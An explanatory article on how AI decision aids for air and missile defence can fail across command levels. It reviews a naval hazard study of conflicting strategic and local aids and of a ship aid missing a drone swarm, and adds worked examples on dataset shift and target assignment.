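# Hazards of AI Decision Aids for Air and Missile Defence Across Command Levels

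## How air and missile defence is divided between command levels

Air and missile defence means finding aircraft, drones and missiles in flight, deciding what they are and whose they are, and shooting down the hostile ones. Armed forces divide this work among several command levels, or echelons. A ship or missile battery does part of it, the headquarters for a whole campaign area does another part, and national leaders reserve a few decisions for themselves. People at all of these levels use decision aids, which are software that classifies objects in the air, ranks them by danger or recommends what to fire at. (The US Navy literature also uses the term "battle management aid".) Older aids follow rules that engineers wrote, while newer ones use machine learning to derive their behaviour from examples. An aid that suits the data and goals of one level can give poor advice at another, and when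 a crew passes a mistake to the next headquarters, staff there can take it for an established fact.

### Who commands what

In a US-led campaign, a joint force commander directs all the services in the area and appoints an area air defence commander to run the defence of the whole theatre. According to the U.S. Air Force's *Counterair Operations* (2019), the post normally goes to the officer who already commands the air forces. The service has since revised that text in light of the April 2023 joint doctrine, according to its *Summary of Key Changes for AFDP 3-01, Counterair Operations*. In a large theatre, the area commander can assign regions, and sectors within them, to subordinate commanders. Belton (2025) argues in *The Case for a Marine Corps Regional Air Defense Commander* that the Marines should have a regional post.

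NATO has a similar chain of command. Its *Allied Joint Doctrine for Air and Space Operations* (2026) normally puts the alliance's air power under one air commander, whose headquarters is at Ramstein, Germany, and who answers to the Supreme Allied Commander Europe. Combined air operations centres and radar control centres work below that headquarters.

| Command level | Who acts there | What they know best | Time for one object |
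|---|---|---|---|
| Strategic | National leaders; in NATO also the Supreme Allied Commander | Satellite warning of missile launches, intelligence, political stakes | About half an hour for an intercontinental missile; seldom involved with a single aircraft |
| Theatre | Area air defence commander, in an air operations centre | Planned flights, the merged picture from all sensors, stocks of interceptors | Minutes |
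| Region or sector | Sector commander, often in a radar control centre | Local radars, airborne radar, positions of friendly fighters | Minutes |
| Tactical | Ship, battalion, battery or fighter | Their own radar in full detail, the object's radio emissions, sometimes a view of it | Seconds to minutes |

Both systems rest on centralised control and decentralised execution. Under NATO's definition, a commander keeps the authority to direct actions towards the objectives but delegates their execution to subordinates or whoever is on the scene. Control is centralised because aircraft are scarce and one person has to settle competing claims on them. Commanders delegate execution because no one person can follow every engagement at once and the links to headquarters may fail.

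Good communications strain this arrangement. In an account of the war in Afghanistan reprinted by the U.S. Air Force, the analyst Benjamin Lambeth writes that senior leaders with live pictures intervened in tactical decisions simply because they could. Approvals took longer, and some fast-moving targets escaped. These were ground targets, for which a minute's delay usually does less harm than in air defence.

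### From a radar echo to a shared track

Suppose a ship's radar detects an unknown aircraft 200 kilometres away, heading for the ship at 250 metres per second, an ordinary speed for an airliner. It will be overhead in a little over 13 minutes. If the captain wants a decision before it comes within 40 kilometres, the crew has 10 minutes and 40 seconds, and the aircraft comes 15 kilometres closer with every minute of discussion. The crew has far less time to respond to a missile skimming the waves. The curve of the earth hides a missile flying at 5 metres from a radar 20 metres above the sea until the missile is about 28 kilometres away, and at 300 metres per second it covers that distance in about 90 seconds.

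Detection happens at the tactical level or on an airborne radar and at first yields only an echo. Software or an operator must join successive echoes into a track, which is the record of one object's position, speed, number and assumed identity. A decision aid at this stage separates real objects from clutter and decides which echo belongs to which track. It can miss an object, lose one, or mistake two objects for each other when their paths cross.

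The ship then shares the track over a data link, a radio network that carries messages in a fixed format between units. Link 16 is the main one in NATO. Each shared track has a number so that people on different ships can refer to the same object. Normally the unit with the best data on an object reports it, and the others display that report. A track may therefore appear on twenty screens when only one radar is observing the aircraft. Two units can also report the same aircraft under different numbers until their systems merge the tracks and drop one number. The dropped number may later be reused for a different object. Operators also don't all see the same identity information, because older and newer links use different message standards and displays vary.

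### What it is, and whose it is

Classification determines what kind of object a track represents, such as an airliner, a fighter or a ballistic missile. Identification determines whether that object is friendly, hostile, neutral or unknown. The U.S. Air Force treats both as parts of "combat identification", along with the object's intent, which no sensor measures directly.

The ship's crew can classify a contact by its speed, altitude, climb and radar emissions. To identify it, they use IFF (identification friend or foe), equipment that sends a coded radio query to an aircraft's transponder and reads the reply. Airliners reply in a civil mode. Military aircraft can reply in encrypted modes, and NATO's airspace control doctrine, *AJP-3.3.5*, makes the newest, Mode 5, the standard for entering a theatre. A valid encrypted reply is good evidence that an aircraft is friendly, but getting no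 reply is weak evidence that it is hostile, because transponders break, crews set wrong codes and an aircraft's own body can block the signal.

Without a positive identification, the ship's crew relies on procedure. They treat an aircraft as friendly if it keeps to an agreed corridor, height and speed, and may treat it as hostile if it doesn't. Theatre headquarters staff have the list of planned military flights and may know where the aircraft took off, but the crew has fresher radar data and can notice that the aircraft is climbing while an old report still shows it descending. The area commander sets the criteria and usually delegates the judgement to the tactical level, provided that the people there can make it in time. A decision aid can compare clues within a second, but only those that reach its own level.

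### Ranking, firing and checking the result

The next step is to rank the threats. A ship's decision aid typically ranks them by how soon each could arrive and how close it will pass. A theatre staff ranks them by what they endanger, using the joint force commander's list of ports, airfields and headquarters to defend. The choice of weapon also depends on range, readiness and stock. A battery's crew knows which of its launchers work, while the theatre staff knows how many interceptors remain elsewhere and what attack may come tomorrow.

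Engagement authority is the power to order fire. It is separate from the authority to identify a track and the authority to prepare a weapon against it. In US doctrine, it starts with the joint force commander, who normally delegates it to the area commander, who may delegate it further. The level can differ by type of target. In a typical arrangement, individual missile batteries decide whether to fire on ballistic missiles, short-range units decide for cruise missiles and drones, and a sector commander or higher decides for aircraft. The U.S. Air Force notes that a radar control centre may be the lowest level allowed to order fire where the means of identification are limited.

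Classification therefore also determines who decides. If a crew or an aid mistakes the unknown aircraft for a ballistic missile, the decision moves from a headquarters that has minutes to check flight plans to a battery that has only seconds and a single radar.

Commanders adjust this further with a weapons control status. Under "free", units may fire at anything they have not positively identified as friendly. Under "tight", they may fire only at objects they have identified as hostile, and under "hold", only in self-defence or on a specific order. A unit keeps the right to defend itself under every status, so the captain need not wait for the theatre commander if the aircraft seems about to attack the ship. The U.S. Air Force adds that this right may not extend to defending others.

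After firing, the crew must judge whether the interceptor hit. A hazard study from the US Naval Postgraduate School, *Evaluation of the Safety Risks in Developing and Implementing Automated Battle Management* (Cruz, Hoopes and colleagues, 2021), finds that an aid may record a miss as a kill, or report the miss too late for a second shot. It finds comparable faults earlier in the sequence, including a friend marked as a threat, an outdated recommendation, and a launcher that is not ready. The unit's own sensors may be the only ones that show the result in time, but the theatre staff will plan the next engagement from the unit's report.

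### Fixed rules and learned models

Militaries have been able to automate these steps for decades. Aegis, the combat system on many US Navy ships, and Patriot, the US Army's missile system, can assign identities to tracks automatically by fixed rules. A simplified rule might mark an object as a presumed enemy if it gives no IFF reply, is outside every corridor and is closing faster than a set speed. Engineers can read such a rule and test cases on either side of each threshold. The rule still fails when a threshold does not suit the location or an input is wrong. According to US doctrine, automatic identification can lead forces to fire on friends or civilians, or can shield an enemy from attack.

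Engineers train a learned model on data instead of writing its threshold themselves. In the most common method, training adjusts a large set of numerical weights until the model's outputs match the labels on many recorded or simulated tracks. The model can pick up combinations of clues that no engineer would have thought to specify. In *The JAPCC AI Handbook*, written for a NATO-affiliated air power centre, Chochtoulas, Nayyar and colleagues (2026) warn that such systems can reproduce biases in their data and fail unpredictably in conditions the data does not cover.

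Both rule-based and learned aids can carry the assumptions of one command level to another. For example, a closing-speed rule that works in the open ocean will flag airliners near a busy airport. If the rule is written down, an officer who suspects this problem can find the speed threshold and have it changed. In a learned model, the same assumption comes from the mix of training tracks, and correcting it takes new data, retraining and retesting.

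### The case for decision aids

The argument for these aids starts from how little time an operator has for each track. If thirty unknown tracks appear instead of one, a single operator has about 21 seconds for each within the ship's 10 minutes and 40 seconds. Jones, Kress and colleagues (2020), in *Leveraging Artificial Intelligence (AI) for Air and Missile Defense (AMD)*, describe crews overwhelmed by shorter decision cycles, more data and more systems to manage. They modelled an engagement by dividing the time that an incoming threat allows among the steps, then simulated cases from human decisions under low stress to full automation under high stress. They left the timing of human decisions and the use of such aids at other operational levels to future work.

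Speed is only part of the difficulty. Burns, Collier and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Artificial Intelligence Methods for Use in Kill Chain Functions*, note that threats can also be unexpected and hard to identify with certainty, and they match different AI methods to different steps of the engagement. Cruz and colleagues cite 1993 research on Aegis cruisers, which found that the hardest part of an operator's job was understanding the situation rather than engaging a threat. This is a good reason to use decision aids for tracking and identification, even where a human decides whether to fire. However, these steps come early in the engagement, so an error by the aid can carry through all the steps that follow.

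Even without decision aids, a tired crew can misread a track, and a crew that waits for certainty may let a missile through. During a mass attack, US commanders may knowingly accept weaker identification, and more risk to their own aircraft, to stop it. A fair assessment of an aid therefore compares it with an unaided crew under the same load.

### How levels fail together

A lower command level can pass its errors to a higher one. If a ship wrongly marks an unknown aircraft as hostile, the data link shows that label at headquarters. Staff there who have no other sensor on the aircraft must rely on the ship's label, but the ship's crew may take their approval as confirmation that the label is right. In at least two shoot-downs, a higher command approved fire on a track that the unit below had misidentified.

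Double counting, or treating a repeated report as new evidence, makes this worse. Suppose the staff begin with a one in ten chance that the aircraft is hostile, and that a "hostile" report is four times as likely for a hostile aircraft as for a harmless one. One report raises the probability to about 31 per cent. If the same report arrives by three routes, with no new observation of the aircraft, and the staff or their aid treat it as three independent reports, the probability rises to 88 per cent.

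Errors can also pass from higher to lower command levels. A theatre headquarters may warn of an imminent attack or label a track hostile based on intelligence that the ship cannot check. The track message includes the label but not the reasoning behind it. Even if the ship's crew has the best view of the aircraft, they may interpret each ambiguous turn as the start of an attack, or stop questioning the label.

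Two levels can also conflict when neither has made a mistake. Cruz and colleagues list as a hazard that aids at different command posts may recommend different actions. For example, a battery might have eight interceptors left when a hostile aircraft approaches. Its own aid recommends firing because the aircraft threatens the battery. The theatre aid recommends saving the interceptors for ballistic missiles that the staff expect against a port higher on the defended list. Both aids have the right track and identity, and each recommendation is correct for its goal. More accurate classification would not resolve the conflict, so the commanders have to agree beforehand which goal takes priority and whether the battery may still fire if the aircraft turns towards it.

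## An airfield defended by two AI aids that disagree

Cruz and four colleagues, all master's students in systems engineering, built the last of their three scenarios around a conflict like this, between an aid that plans for a whole region and an aid that defends one airfield. Two of the five worked for the US Missile Defense Agency and one was a Marine Corps pilot. *Human-Machine Weapons Engagement Decisions* (Johnson, Miller and colleagues, 2021) describes the Navy-sponsored project that included their study. Johnson classified the safety risks of AI decision aids in general, and students studied narrower topics such as trust, data management and, in this case, air and missile defence.

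### The scenario

The airfield is part of a forward operating base that houses friendly aircraft. A Patriot battery defends the airfield. THAAD, a US Army system that intercepts ballistic missiles, covers the base and a nearby city. A Marine Corps radar monitors the airspace and US fighters patrol it. Hostile bombers launch several cruise missiles from long range. The local sensors don't detect the missiles, but early-warning radars elsewhere in the region do, and a strategic aid passes the warning to the aid at the airfield.

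The strategic aid recommends attacking the bombers. The local aid declines, which the team calls "non-concurrence", and turns to the cruise missiles already in flight. The team does not specify the number of aircraft or missiles, the distances, the times, or which aid is right.

Both aids show the same cruise missiles, and neither has misidentified anything, but they differ over how to respond. The local sensors cannot detect the missiles, so the local aid's only information about them is the warning passed down from the higher command level. If the link between the aids failed, they would no longer disagree, but the airfield would lose its warning.

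Cruz and colleagues titled the scenario "Strategic vs. Theater Bias", and by "theater" they mean the airfield's level. But in US doctrine the word means the whole campaign area, so the job they give the strategic aid, coordinating defence across a region, would normally belong to a theatre headquarters. In their concluding chapter, they change the labels to "strategic/operational" for the upper level and "tactical" for the lower one.

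### From a functional model to a risk rating

The team began by modelling a generic engagement in Innoslate, a commercial systems engineering program. They divided the engagement into four functions: sensing the threat, communicating and deciding, engaging, and assessing the kill. They broke each function into smaller steps, mapped the data that passes between them, and asked what could go wrong at each step. They found 30 safety concerns, from a missed detection to a confusing procedure for firing again. They sorted the causes into four types: operational failures within or between systems, errors in programming the AI, attacks by an adversary, and errors in how people and machines interact. They based the airfield scenario on one of the main problems from this exercise, conflicting recommendations from aids at different command posts.

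They then drew a failure-mode tree, which works backwards from an accident to its possible causes. Here the accident is a successful attack on the base. The team put two hazards beneath it: nobody addresses a hostile threat, or somebody addresses it but fails to stop it. Under each hazard they separated failures of the strategic aid from failures at the local level, and the lowest branches are the seven failure modes. The method is good at exposing faults between systems, which a test of either aid alone would miss, but it can only show causes that the analysts thought of.

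Engineers can also put a probability on each branch of such a tree and combine them into a probability for the accident. Cruz and colleagues did not do this, because nobody had yet built an aid whose failures they could count. They call the risks "unquantifiable" and rate them by judgement based on their own experience. They used the format of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology's Risk Management Framework, which federal organisations use to protect their information systems. They give each failure mode one of five levels of likelihood, from low to high, and one of five levels of impact, from negligible to critical. Together, the two levels determine a rating of low, moderate or high.

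The framework suits hazards in which something has clearly broken, such as a power cut or a network intrusion. It suits the airfield less well because both aids can work as designed and still leave the base open to attack.

### The seven failure modes

| Failure mode | Where it occurs | Likelihood | Impact | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aid cannot process non-concurrence | Strategic aid | High | Serious | High |
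| Recommendation updated too late | Strategic aid | Medium-low | Serious | Moderate |
| Mistrust of the strategic aid's recommendation | Local level | Medium-low | Critical | Moderate |
| Insufficient procedure for non-concurrence | Local level | Medium-high | Critical | High |
| Local response not communicated upwards | Local level | Medium | Serious | Moderate |
| Ineffective assignment of forces recommended | Strategic aid | High | Critical | High |
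| Ineffective forces chosen | Local level | High | Critical | High |

The first five failure modes lead to a threat that nobody addresses. If the strategic aid cannot process non-concurrence, it goes on planning as if the fighters were flying towards the bombers even after the local commander has refused, and may send nothing else after them. With an insufficient procedure for non-concurrence, people have no rule for who settles the refusal or how fast. The local commander may also make a sensible choice and fail to report it, so that each level assumes the other is dealing with the bombers.

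A local commander who mistrusts the aid may reject a sound recommendation. A late update can mislead even a commander who trusts the aid. For example, it may instruct fighters to attack bombers that have already fired their remaining missiles and turned for home.

The last two failure modes involve responding to the threat with the wrong forces. The strategic aid might assign fighters too far away to catch the bombers, or the local commander might leave a single Patriot battery to face more missiles than it can handle.

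The seven failures have little to do with bias, despite the scenario's title. Cruz and colleagues classify only one of them, the strategic aid's ineffective assignment of forces, as an error in programming the AI. They class two as purely operational and the other four as a mixture of operational and human-machine failures. No branch of the tree covers biased data or a goal set for the wrong level. Most of these failures could also occur between two rule-based aids, or between two headquarters connected by telephone.

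The reasons for the ratings are a larger problem. All four high ratings assume that the engineers in this scenario did not program the aids to consider each other's recommendations, and the team justifies three of them in almost the same sentences. This assumption is part of the invented story, so a "high" likelihood means that the failure is likely in an aid that lacks the relevant function, but does not show how many real aids would lack it. For mistrust, the team assumes the opposite and rates the likelihood medium-low because engineers *would* program the aids to work together. The late update is also medium-low, because time limits would be in place. The seven ratings describe two different designs, one with safeguards and one without, so a reader cannot use them to decide which failure deserves attention first.

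The team averaged the seven ratings and called the scenario's overall risk high. They don't give a formula. The simplest would count low as 1, moderate as 2 and high as 3, which gives an average of 2.57 and rounds to high. However, the team rated the late update moderate in their detailed assessment but low in their summary of the scenario. With the low rating, the average falls to 2.43, which rounds to moderate.

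Their concluding chapter contradicts itself more directly. They first put the probability of a conflict between the strategic and tactical levels at "low", but further down the same page they give "bias and focus drift" a likelihood of 4 out of 5, which they label medium-high, with severe consequences. The second rating could be higher because it covers drift as well as bias. The team had earlier described drift as a gradual change in the relation between an aid's inputs and the correct outputs. But they don't offer this explanation, and the detailed ratings are much closer to 4 than to low. The chart that accompanies the final ratings also places the three scenarios at three different severities, although the text gives all of them a severity of 4.

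These objections weaken the ratings more than they weaken the list of failure modes. Each failure mode describes a way two working aids and their crews could let an attack through, and a designer can check for it without knowing its probability. Johnson and colleagues recommend further risk analysis of these scenarios.

### Bombers or missiles

The study does not show how far apart the goals of two sound aids must be before they disagree. A constructed example, with numbers chosen for easy arithmetic, gives a figure. Two bombers carry eight unfired missiles between them, two meant for this airfield and six for other sites in the theatre. Four more missiles are already flying towards the airfield. The fighters can stop the bombers before they fire again or stop the four missiles, but not both.

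| Fighters attack | Missiles stopped, whole theatre | Missiles stopped, airfield only | Missiles still to reach the airfield | Missiles still to reach other sites |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The two bombers | 8 | 2 | 4 | 0 |
| The four missiles in flight | 4 | 4 | 2 | 6 |

An aid that counts losses across the theatre ranks the bombers first, by 8 to 4, while one that counts only losses at the airfield ranks the missiles first, by 4 to 2.

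The two goals are the ends of a scale. If an aid counts a missile aimed at another site as 1 and a missile aimed at the airfield as *w*, attacking the bombers is worth 2*w* + 6 and attacking the missiles in flight is worth 4*w*. Attacking the missiles is therefore worth more when *w* is greater than 3. So if the staff consider a hit on this airfield more than three times as bad as a hit elsewhere, perhaps because the fighters have nowhere else to land, the theatre aid should recommend what the local aid recommends. The aids differ only in the value of *w*, which a commander has to set.

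Patriot changes that number. Suppose the battery stops three of every four missiles that reach it, and the other sites have no defences. If the fighters attack the bombers, four missiles reach Patriot and one gets through on average. If they attack the missiles, two reach Patriot and half a missile gets through on average, but six hit other sites. Attacking the missiles now prevents half a hit on the airfield but allows six elsewhere, so *w* would have to exceed 12. An aid that ignores the other sites would still give the missiles priority.

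Engineers call this kind of choice the weapon-target assignment problem. *Distributed Marginal Return* (2026) reviews earlier models with quite different aims, such as destroying the most targets, protecting the defended assets and keeping down the cost of the weapons. Some software makes the aim explicit. In *Generalized Intelligence for Tactical Decision-Making* (2025), a language model assigns ten interceptors to ten incoming targets around three defended assets, and takes each asset's priority as an input. An officer who disagrees with such an aid can look up the priorities, which would not be possible if the model had learned them from theatre commanders' past decisions.

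The local aid may also be wrong about how best to protect its own site. It may have chosen the missiles only because they were nearer, and firing at the nearest threat first is not always the best defence. *Safety in AI-Enabled Warfare Decision Aids* (Johnson, 2022) reports simulations by Daniel Edwards in which a ship used a laser to defend itself against a drone swarm. The ship won 66 per cent of 161 runs when it fired at the closest drone first, and 89 per cent of 112 runs when it fired at the armed drone first.

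Experiments with office tasks give some idea of how much performance can suffer when AI agents have separate goals. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) compared one AI agent that served several users with teams in which each user had a separate agent. In one task, researchers shared an overnight computing budget that was too small for all their jobs. With Anthropic's model Claude Opus 5, the single agent achieved 64 per cent of the best possible value, while a team of agents that could message one another achieved 30 per cent. In another task, the agents had to get software fixes approved before a deadline. The single Opus 5 agent achieved 92 per cent and the teams achieved 81 per cent. When the experimenters told all the agents the release manager's order of priority, the teams rose to about 97 per cent. This supports the idea that the shared ranking matters more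 than having one aid in charge, at least in a small task with a clear ranking.

A third task, in which agents arranged group orders and bookings and one user made a special request, bears on the failure to communicate a local response. In at least 94 per cent of the completed runs, somebody had sent the request to the agent that placed the order, but that agent had the message among its inputs when it ordered in only 47 to 67 per cent of runs, depending on the model. A strategic aid could likewise issue its next recommendation before processing a refusal it had received. The comparison is limited because the office agents had equal standing and faced no enemy. At the airfield, a commander above both aids could settle the dispute if there were time to ask.

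### Three meanings of bias

Cruz and colleagues describe the conflict as a bias, but they use the word for several different problems. One is a problem of data, because a view of the battlefield from the operational level may not be enough to inform the tactical level. Another is a problem of goals, in which competing interests produce conflicting guidance. They also cite research on the tendency of some learning algorithms towards simple answers. Johnson, who advised the team, lists similar causes separately among the root causes of AI failures: bias in the training data, a model trained to the wrong cost function (the formula that training is meant to minimise), and the wrong type of algorithm.

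So far the airfield example has assumed that the bombers will certainly fire their eight missiles unless the fighters stop them. Suppose instead that they fire with probability *p*. Attacking them is then worth 8*p* to the theatre aid, against 4 for attacking the missiles in flight, so the bombers are the better target only if *p* is above one half. If the aid's training data came from a campaign in which bombers nearly always fired a second time, it might estimate *p* at 0.9 and value the attack at 7.2. If crews in this region usually go home after the first launch, and the true figure is 0.3, the attack is worth only 2.4. The aid then recommends the wrong target even by its own goal, an error that data from the right region would correct.

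Better data would not resolve a disagreement caused by different goals. When *p* is 1, both aids can estimate it correctly and still disagree, because the theatre aid counts six missiles that the airfield aid ignores. Calling this a bias in the theatre aid suggests a defect that engineers should remove, but if they made the aid count only the airfield, the other sites would lose their protection.

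The preference for simple answers is harder to connect to command levels. The team does so using decision trees, which are models that classify a case through a series of questions, such as "Is it a bomber?" and "Has it fired?", with an answer at the end of each branch. The team compares a small tree to the tactical level and a much larger tree to the strategic level, then quotes a remark that some algorithms stop searching once a small tree fits the training data.

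### Testing the decision-tree analogy

The remark comes from Dietterich and Kong (1995), in *Machine Learning Bias, Statistical Bias, and Statistical Variance of Decision Tree Algorithms*. They define bias in machine learning as any basis for choosing one general rule over another, apart from agreement with the training examples. An absolute bias limits the search to one family of rules, such as straight-line boundaries. A relative bias favours some rules over others, and their example is a preference for small trees. Neither is a fault in itself, because an algorithm without any bias would have to treat every rule that fits the examples as equally good, and so could not predict a new case.

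In their account, small and large trees are rival explanations of the same data. A tree's size is the number of questions it contains, not the size of the territory it covers. A theatre-wide policy such as "always attack bombers first" is a tiny tree, while a sensible rule for one airfield might need dozens of questions about range, fuel and the state of Patriot's launchers. The analogy also gets the direction of the bias wrong. If small trees stood for the tactical level, an algorithm that preferred them would favour the airfield, but the study's concern is that the strategic aid's recommendation served the strategic level.

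So the paper does not support the claim about command levels, but it does support a narrower claim that would have served the team better. Suppose that in every training example the fighters had time to attack the bombers and return for any missiles. A tree that asked only "Are there bombers in range?" would fit all of these examples, and so would a larger tree that also asked whether missiles were already close to the airfield. The algorithm would choose the smaller tree, and the aid would lack the question about missiles, which the airfield's defenders need. The preference for simplicity does some harm here, but only because none of the examples required the second question. A few examples that the smaller tree got wrong would make the algorithm keep searching for a tree that fit.

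Dietterich and Kong measured how much damage too strong a preference can do. They trained C4.5, a common tree algorithm, on many random samples of 200 examples from an artificial problem with six classes. They counted a test point as a bias error if more than half of the resulting trees got it wrong, and attributed the rest of the average error to variance, the differences between trees caused by random sampling. The trees made 2,834 errors on average, 1,788 due to bias and 1,046 to variance. They then required at least 25 examples at the end of every branch, which limited each tree to eight branches. The average rose to 4,476 errors, 4,281 of them due to bias. A model that is too simple for its task can go wrong in the same systematic way, although the problem here was artificial and most modern learned models are neural networks, which do not search through trees from small to large.

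Dietterich and Kong's main conclusion concerns variance, which the airfield study does not consider. On another of their problems, with two classes and a diagonal boundary, variance accounted for 644 of 821 errors. Two aids with the same goal, algorithm and source of data can therefore disagree because each learned from a different sample. Engineers could test for this by retraining both aids several times on fresh samples. If the recommendations keep changing, the changes come from variance, and combining many models may reduce it. When Dietterich and Kong let 200 trees vote on the six-class problem, the variance fell from 1,046 errors to 581, though the bias rose from 1,788 to 2,067. If the strategic aid recommends the bombers after every retraining and the local aid always recommends the missiles, the engineers could give both aids the same value of *w*. If the disagreement then disappears,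 it came from the goals. Otherwise, it probably came from the data.

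## A ship's aid that learned drone swarms were harmless

The airfield's two aids disagreed because they had different goals. In another scenario from Cruz and colleagues, a single aid has the right goal, protecting its ship, but fails because of a gap in its data.

Engineers train this aid on many kinds of tactical threat so that it can be used by any US combatant command, most of which cover a single region of the world. An Aegis destroyer carrying the aid patrols contested waters. The aid has data on earlier drone swarms, which were all harmless and probably there to watch the ship. When a much smaller swarm approaches, the aid does not recognise it as a threat, and the drones attack the ship.

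The team traces the failure both to the data engineers used during development and to learning that continues at sea, which need different checks. Engineers can search a fixed training set and find that it contains no hostile swarms. An aid that keeps learning changes with every encounter, so two ships that left port with identical software could later give different advice about the same swarm. In either case, no example contradicted the rule that swarms are harmless, just as no example made the small decision tree include a test for missiles. An adversary could also shape what an aid learns by controlling what it observes.

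### Nine failure modes and the opposite error

| Failure mode | Likelihood | Impact | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty base algorithms | Medium-low | Critical | Moderate |
| Outdated data on enemy tactics | Medium | Serious | Moderate |
| Training data leaked to the enemy | Low | Critical | Moderate |
| Meaningless patterns used | Medium-high | Critical | High |
| Training data overwritten or lost | Low | Moderate | Low |
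| Wrong priority between new data and training data | Medium-low | Serious | Moderate |
| Outdated data on enemy forces | Medium | Serious | Moderate |
| Response recommended too late | Medium-high | Serious | High |
| Ineffective response recommended | High | Critical | High |

The first six failure modes can make the aid misidentify the swarm, and the last three can leave the ship with a poor response even if the aid identifies the swarm correctly. The team again averages the ratings and calls the overall risk high, although the simple count used for the airfield gives 2.22, which rounds to moderate.

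None of the nine describes the problem in the story, which is that the data contained no hostile swarms. "Meaningless patterns" comes closest, and the team rates it likely because the aid "did not have the right data". For outdated data, the team recommends updates at least monthly, but an update cannot include an example of an attack that nobody has recorded. The entry on new data and training data raises the good question of how much weight a few recent sightings should have against a large older data set, but the team's assessment discusses how the aid should rank threats and does not answer it.

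The team also drew a tree for the opposite error, in which the aid mistakes a harmless swarm for a threat and the ship fires on it. They write that this may not be a safety concern in itself, although it could provoke further attacks, and they don't rate it separately. That may be reasonable for pilotless drones, but a ship's aid also has to classify aircraft with people on board.

The plan to give every command the same aid adds a risk that the study does not list. The aid on a second destroyer nearby would have the same gap in its training data. If both ships reported the swarm as harmless, headquarters staff might take the second report as confirmation, even though both labels came from the same mistake.

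### How the origin of the data affects a classifier

A classifier depends on how common each class was in its training data and on what each class looked like to the sensors. Statisticians call a change in either between training and use "dataset shift".

The proportions of the classes may differ. Nearly all drones near a busy port may belong to hobbyists and surveyors, while nearly all those near a front line may be military.

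The sensors may differ too. A radar with fine resolution may show a swarm as twenty tracks, while an older one merges it into three. An aid that learned to count drones on the first radar will miscount them on the second.

A label depends on who assigned it and what that person knew. In the destroyer's case, "non-hostile" meant only that the drones had not attacked. Another command might label the same surveillance drones as hostile because they were helping the enemy find the ship. If engineers merge the two commands' records, the aid learns from contradictory labels.

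Aircraft also fly differently in different regions. If an aid was trained on ocean traffic, its training data may not include any harmless airliners descending towards the water and turning, as airliners do near an island airport.

Finally, all of these can change over time even in one place, as enemies adopt new tactics and companies sell new drones. *A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems* (Kapusta, Jin and colleagues, 2025), written largely by staff of the Pentagon's AI office, adds that a sensor's deterioration can change the data a system receives.

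### What a change in proportions does to an alarm

Suppose an aid flags 95 per cent of hostile tracks and wrongly flags 5 per cent of harmless ones. Its testers use 1,000 tracks, half of them hostile. The aid flags 475 of the 500 hostile tracks and 25 of the 500 harmless ones, so 95 per cent of its alarms are right. The navy then sends it to a region where only 20 tracks in 1,000 are hostile. It flags 19 of those 20, but also 49 of the 980 harmless tracks. Only 19 of its 68 alarms, or about 28 per cent, are right.

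The unchanged software classifies 95 per cent of all tracks correctly in both places, so a test report that gave only this figure would not show the difference.

Whether a 28 per cent chance justifies firing depends on how bad each error would be. Assume that firing prevents the attack, and that the captain considers a hit on the ship ten times as bad as shooting down something harmless. Firing is then the better choice whenever the chance that the track is hostile exceeds 1 in 11, or about 9 per cent. A captain might accept that ratio for drones. If the track could be an airliner, and the captain considers the two errors equally bad, the chance must exceed 50 per cent.

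### Correcting for the new proportions

If the aid gives a probability for each track, engineers can adjust it for a new region without retraining. The calculation is easiest with odds, which are the chance that a track is hostile divided by the chance that it is not:

corrected odds = aid's odds × (odds of a hostile track in the new region ÷ odds in the training data)

In symbols, if *p* is the aid's probability, *h* the hostile share in training and *h*′ the share in the new region, the corrected probability *p*′ satisfies

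*p*′ ÷ (1 − *p*′) = [*p* ÷ (1 − *p*)] × [*h*′ ÷ (1 − *h*′)] ÷ [*h* ÷ (1 − *h*)]

Suppose an aid trained on equal numbers of hostile and harmless tracks gives one track a 95 per cent probability of being hostile, or odds of 19 to 1. In a region where 2 per cent of tracks are hostile, the odds that an average track is hostile are 1 to 49. Multiplying the two gives corrected odds of 19 to 49, again about 28 per cent. The aid would have to output 99.9 per cent for the corrected probability to reach 95 per cent.

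The correction can also raise a probability. If 2 per cent of the swarms in the training data were hostile and the aid gives a new swarm a 28 per cent chance of being hostile, the corrected figure is 95 per cent in waters where half of all swarms are hostile. The destroyer's crew would have needed a correction in this direction, but the formula could not have provided one, because with no hostile swarms in training, *h* is zero and the calculation divides by zero.

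The formula also fails if hostile or harmless tracks look different in the new region. Hostile swarms may be large in the training region and small in the new one, and reweighting the proportions does not help the aid recognise small hostile swarms. The aid's original probabilities must also be accurate. For example, about 95 of every 100 tracks in the training region that it rated 95 per cent likely to be hostile must have been hostile.

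The hardest requirement is knowing the new share of hostile tracks, which may change overnight when a war begins. Engineers can estimate it from how often the aid raises an alarm. With the error rates above, the aid flags 5 per cent of tracks if none are hostile and 95 per cent if all are. If it flags 6.8 per cent, the hostile share is (6.8 − 5) ÷ (95 − 5), or 2 per cent.

But suppose that harmless aircraft in this region fly unusually and set off the aid 8 per cent of the time instead of 5. The aid now flags 9.7 per cent of tracks. The same calculation still assumes 5 per cent, so it counts the extra alarms as hostile aircraft and puts the hostile share at 5.3 per cent. After the correction, the crew would believe that 51 per cent of alarms are right, when the true figure is about 20.

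### Classifiers in unfamiliar places

Some of the most detailed recent measurements come from radar images of ground vehicles. Shaya (2026), in *How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?*, trained neural networks to tell apart 40 types of civilian vehicle. Networks trained on images from sandstone and bare soil identified 96.8 per cent of vehicles in other images from the same places, but 22.8 per cent in images from a factory area, a city and woodland.

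Shaya then blanked out the vehicles and trained networks on the background alone. They still scored 75.6 per cent in the familiar places, but 6.9 per cent in the new ones. Networks given only the vehicle scored 30.8 per cent in the new places, better than those given the whole image. So the whole-image networks had partly learned to recognise the ground, which lowered their scores in new places. But most of the loss remained without the background, so the vehicles' radar images must also have differed between places.

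In another experiment, Shaya kept the number of training images fixed and varied the radar's downward viewing angle. Average accuracy was 57 per cent when the test angle was 15 degrees from the nearest training angle, 39 per cent at 30 degrees and 26 per cent at 45. Spreading the same number of images over more angles didn't help. Networks trained only on images from 30 degrees scored 71 per cent on images from 45 degrees, but those that had half their training images from 15 degrees instead scored 64. A single aid for every command may likewise do worse in one region if engineers use part of a limited stock of examples to cover others.

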